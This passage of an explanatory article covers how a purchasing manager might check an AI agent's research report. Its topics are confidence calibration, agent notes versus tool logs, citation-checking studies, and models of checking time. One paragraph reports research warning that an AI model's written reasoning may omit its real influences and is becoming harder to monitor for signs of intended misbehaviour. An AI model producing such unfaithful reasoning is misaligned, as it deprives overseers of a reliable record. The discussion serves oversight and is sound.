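| Apple made up 63.33% of his portfolio in March 2025 | 6 |
| Coca-Cola made up 11.07% of Berkshire Hathaway's portfolio in 2025 | 3 |

Yuan and colleagues say that claims with clear, objective evidence get high scores, and they give Duan's Apple holding as an example. But that claim scored 6, which is not high by their own threshold. The Coca-Cola figure is just as easy to look up and has a low score. A reader could not tell from these scores what the agent had found hard to establish.

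The usual test of such scores is calibration. If an agent marks claims as 80% certain, about 80% of them should be true. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts the answers into groups by their stated confidence and compares each group with its actual accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total. Suppose a report has 50 claims marked 90%, of which 40 are true, and 50 marked 60%, of which 30 are true. The first group is off by 10 points and the second by none, so the error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.05.

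The search model's error was 0.34, compared with 0.36 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.39 for GPT-4o. Yuan and colleagues use a normalised version of the measure, so 0.34 may not mean a gap of exactly 34 percentage points, but it is far from zero and barely better than an ordinary model's error. They measured it on benchmark questions with known answers and did not check whether claims marked 8 in a finished report were true more often than claims marked 3. Their abstract says the method "significantly increases user trust", but they tested accuracy, calibration and report quality, not trust.

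Good calibration would not be enough either. If 78% of an agent's claims are true and it gives every claim a confidence score of 78%, it is perfectly calibrated, but the manager can't use the scores to choose what to check. The scores also depend on what the agent has read so far. Clause 14.2 plainly gives 30 days, so an agent that has not opened Schedule 4 could reasonably give the wrong deadline a high score.

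### The agent's notes as a record of its reasons

Many agents show the working notes that the model writes between tool calls, and these can expose weak inferences. In the run on Duan, the model wrote in its notes that he might avoid borrowing because his portfolio is "cash-heavy". None of the search results mentioned cash, and according to one, Apple shares made up more than 60% of the portfolio. The suggestion did not reach the answer, but if it had, someone reading the notes could have caught it.

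The notes are an incomplete record of why the model wrote what it did. Everything else in the context also influences the next step, and the notes may omit the passage that affected it most. They may also include a sensible reason that made no difference to the result. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from many organisations, recommends monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave. It calls the method promising but imperfect, and warns that it may not keep working on future models. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for oversight.

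The log of tool calls is firmer evidence than the agent's notes, because the harness writes it. If the log has no call that opened Schedule 4, the agent did not open it as a separate file, even if it wrote in its notes that it did. If there is such a call, the manager still has to check that the agent understood the schedule. For a question such as "Why does the report give 30 days?", the manager should start with the log and use the notes as a hint about where to look.

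### Whether readers open the citations

In May 2025, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Of those who answered a question about checking AI output, about 75% said they checked it at least some of the time.

The figure was much lower in an experiment that recorded behaviour. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate how much they trusted each answer. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. Even that overstates real checking, because holding the mouse over a citation to see the web address counted as a check. Participants had made up their questions for a paid study, so they had little reason to care whether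 the short answers were right. A manager with a contract at stake would probably check more.

Citations increased trust whether or not participants looked at them, and five citations increased it no more than one did. Participants who saw citations taken at random from other people's questions trusted those answers less than answers with relevant citations. Participants also trusted answers less when they had checked them, although doubt may have led them to check.

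In a larger experiment, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, had 4,927 American adults rate AI search results on subjects such as vaccines and inflation. Adding references raised trust by the same amount whether they were valid, broken or invented. This differs from Ding and colleagues' result, perhaps because an invented reference on the right subject is harder to spot at a glance than a link from an unrelated question. The consulting firms' invented papers were also on the right subject, and listed real researchers as authors.

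Li and Aral also tested confidence marks, which showed uncertain passages in orange and, for some participants, confident ones in green. The marks lowered trust, even when green passages appeared alongside the orange. People who saw them also clicked on fewer links and spent less time on the results, while references increased both clicks and time spent. If readers of reports behave the same way, confidence marks could make them more doubtful without making them check more.

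*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of helping people judge whether an AI tool had extracted data correctly: showing the full source, retrieved passages, or an explanation written by a language model. The explanations let people judge quickly but made them less likely to detect errors. A report-writing agent should therefore show the relevant source text beside each claim, instead of a paragraph explaining why the claim is right.

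Experts miss errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors (55% of the largest and 29% of the smallest) and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Ratings are partly a matter of opinion, so a wrong notice period should be easier to catch if the reader checks it against the contract.

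In the survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 reviewers of academic papers said they do not check references thoroughly, even though they have a professional duty to be careful.

Few such experiments exist, and Kelley and colleagues note that there is little research on how people check AI output in ordinary use. None of the experiments here gave readers a long report with planted errors and counted how many they found, though that test would be the most relevant to the purchasing manager's problem.

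### Three ways to spend the checking time

If the finished report on the six contracts has 150 factual claims and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all takes seven and a half hours.

Sampling is the simplest way to reduce checking time. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) advises students to check every reference that a model produced from memory. For tools that extract facts from papers they have retrieved, it describes a 25% sample as enough for most purposes, with claims drawn from each part of the material. This is teaching advice rather than a measured result. For 150 claims, a 25% sample means checking 38, which takes just under two hours.

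If 22% of the claims had grounding errors, as with the best agents in DeepHalluBench, the sample would contain about eight errors, and the manager could reject the report. But as with spot checks of the register, a sample can easily miss one serious mistake. Even a report with nine errors would produce an error-free sample about 7% of the time.

The manager could instead check the claims that would change a decision. Peer reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) similarly proposed dividing effort according to each citation's importance. For each contract, the claims might be the renewal date, notice period, price change and cost of leaving. That makes 24 claims in total, which would take 72 minutes to check. Another ten minutes per contract would let the manager look through the file for schedules and letters missing from the report.

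The table assumes that the manager notices any error in a passage they open, which is optimistic.

| Method | Time | Finds a figure miscopied from clause 14.2? | Finds that Schedule 4 changes the deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 7 h 30 min | Yes | Only if the manager follows the words "subject to Schedule 4" |
| 25% sample | 1 h 54 min | 25% chance | At most a 25% chance |
| Decisive claims, plus a look through each file | 2 h 12 min | Yes | Yes |

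Checking by importance does better here because the manager spends some of the time on the files themselves instead of the report's citations. It depends on the manager knowing which facts matter, and it would miss an error in a claim that looked harmless. Also checking ten random claims from the rest of the report would take half an hour and give some protection against such errors.

Software can do part of the checking. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, then ran the papers through several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst 30, and all of them together 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak did not count false alarms, each of which would take the manager a few more minutes to check. The results suggest running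 several checkers over the report and using the manager's own time to look for what might be missing, such as Schedule 4.

### When the manager can check less

A better agent should need less checking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much less with a simple model of a person who checks a draft for one important error. Let *q* be the chance that the draft has the error, *κ* the average time it takes to find an error that is there, *R* the time to repair it and *c* the time it costs later if nobody finds it. The threshold below which checking is no longer worthwhile is:

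*q*† = *κ* / (*c* − *R*)

Above that threshold, the best checking time is:

*V* = *κ* ln(*q* / *q*†)

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten and missing it wastes ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile only while the chance of a remaining error is above 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the person should check each for about 12 minutes. If a better model lowers this to 1%, less than a minute is enough.

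The model also implies that, as long as *q* is above the threshold, a person who follows the rule lets errors through at the same rate, 0.85%, however good the AI is. A better AI saves time but does not make the final work more accurate. Making errors easier to find does improve accuracy, because it lowers the threshold, and this is a reason to include clause numbers and quoted passages.

Someone who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is will save about 12 minutes per draft but lose 33.5 minutes overall once missed errors are counted. Lijo found a similar pattern in an experiment with an AI reviewer that checked short financial briefs. When told that the drafting model made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. A wrong figure then got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew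 the true rate. The exact numbers do not carry over to the manager's report, because the experiment did not involve people and a long report can contain many important errors instead of one.

The manager cannot look up *q* for the company's own contracts. Lijo calculates that someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind, and find no errors in any of them, to be 95% confident that *q* is below 0.85%. At one report a week, that would take nearly seven years, and the supplier would have replaced the model many times by then.

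### Does supervision cancel the time saved?

Some evidence supports the pessimistic view. Lijo reanalysed a study by METR, a research group that evaluates AI, in which experienced software developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools from early 2025. OpenAI announced that leading models could do the professional tasks in its GDPval test about 100 times faster than experts. But once an expert reviews each result and redoes the failures, the speed-up for GPT-5 is only 1.12 to 1.39 times. Even if the model never made a mistake, review time would limit the speed-up to 3.6 times.

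The same GDPval figures also support the other side. A speed-up of 1.12 to 1.39 times means the work takes 11% to 28% less time with every result reviewed. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and a newer one should leave fewer failures to redo. In an invented but plausible example from Lijo, an analyst needs 90 minutes to write a one-page brief by hand. Starting from an AI draft, the analyst finishes in 34 minutes, including checking it against the sources and correcting two wrong figures.

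Which view is right for a report depends largely on how much reading the checker can avoid. To check the six contracts properly, the manager has to read all six files, which is most of the work of writing the report by hand, so the agent mainly saves the drafting. With 600 contracts, or the hundreds of websites that Google's agent can browse, finding the evidence takes far longer than confirming it. Even a full check of 150 claims, at seven and a half hours, would then take much less time than writing the report.

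Each person who receives the report would have to repeat the check to verify it themselves. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), an economic model of AI-written papers, finds that once verification takes more than a certain amount of effort, readers stop doing it and either trust a paper or ignore it. If the manager records which clauses they have read, colleagues can rely on that work instead of repeating it or guessing.

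The time saved must also be weighed against the errors that remain. Lijo divides the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task, which gives the loss per error, in minutes of work, at which the tool stops being worthwhile. Suppose the agent saves the manager four hours per report, but five more reports in every 100 contain a serious error than if the manager had written them. The break-even loss is 240/0.05 = 4,800 minutes, or 80 hours of work, per error. Missing the freight deadline would commit the company to another two years with the carrier, which could easily cost more than 80 hours of the manager's time is worth.
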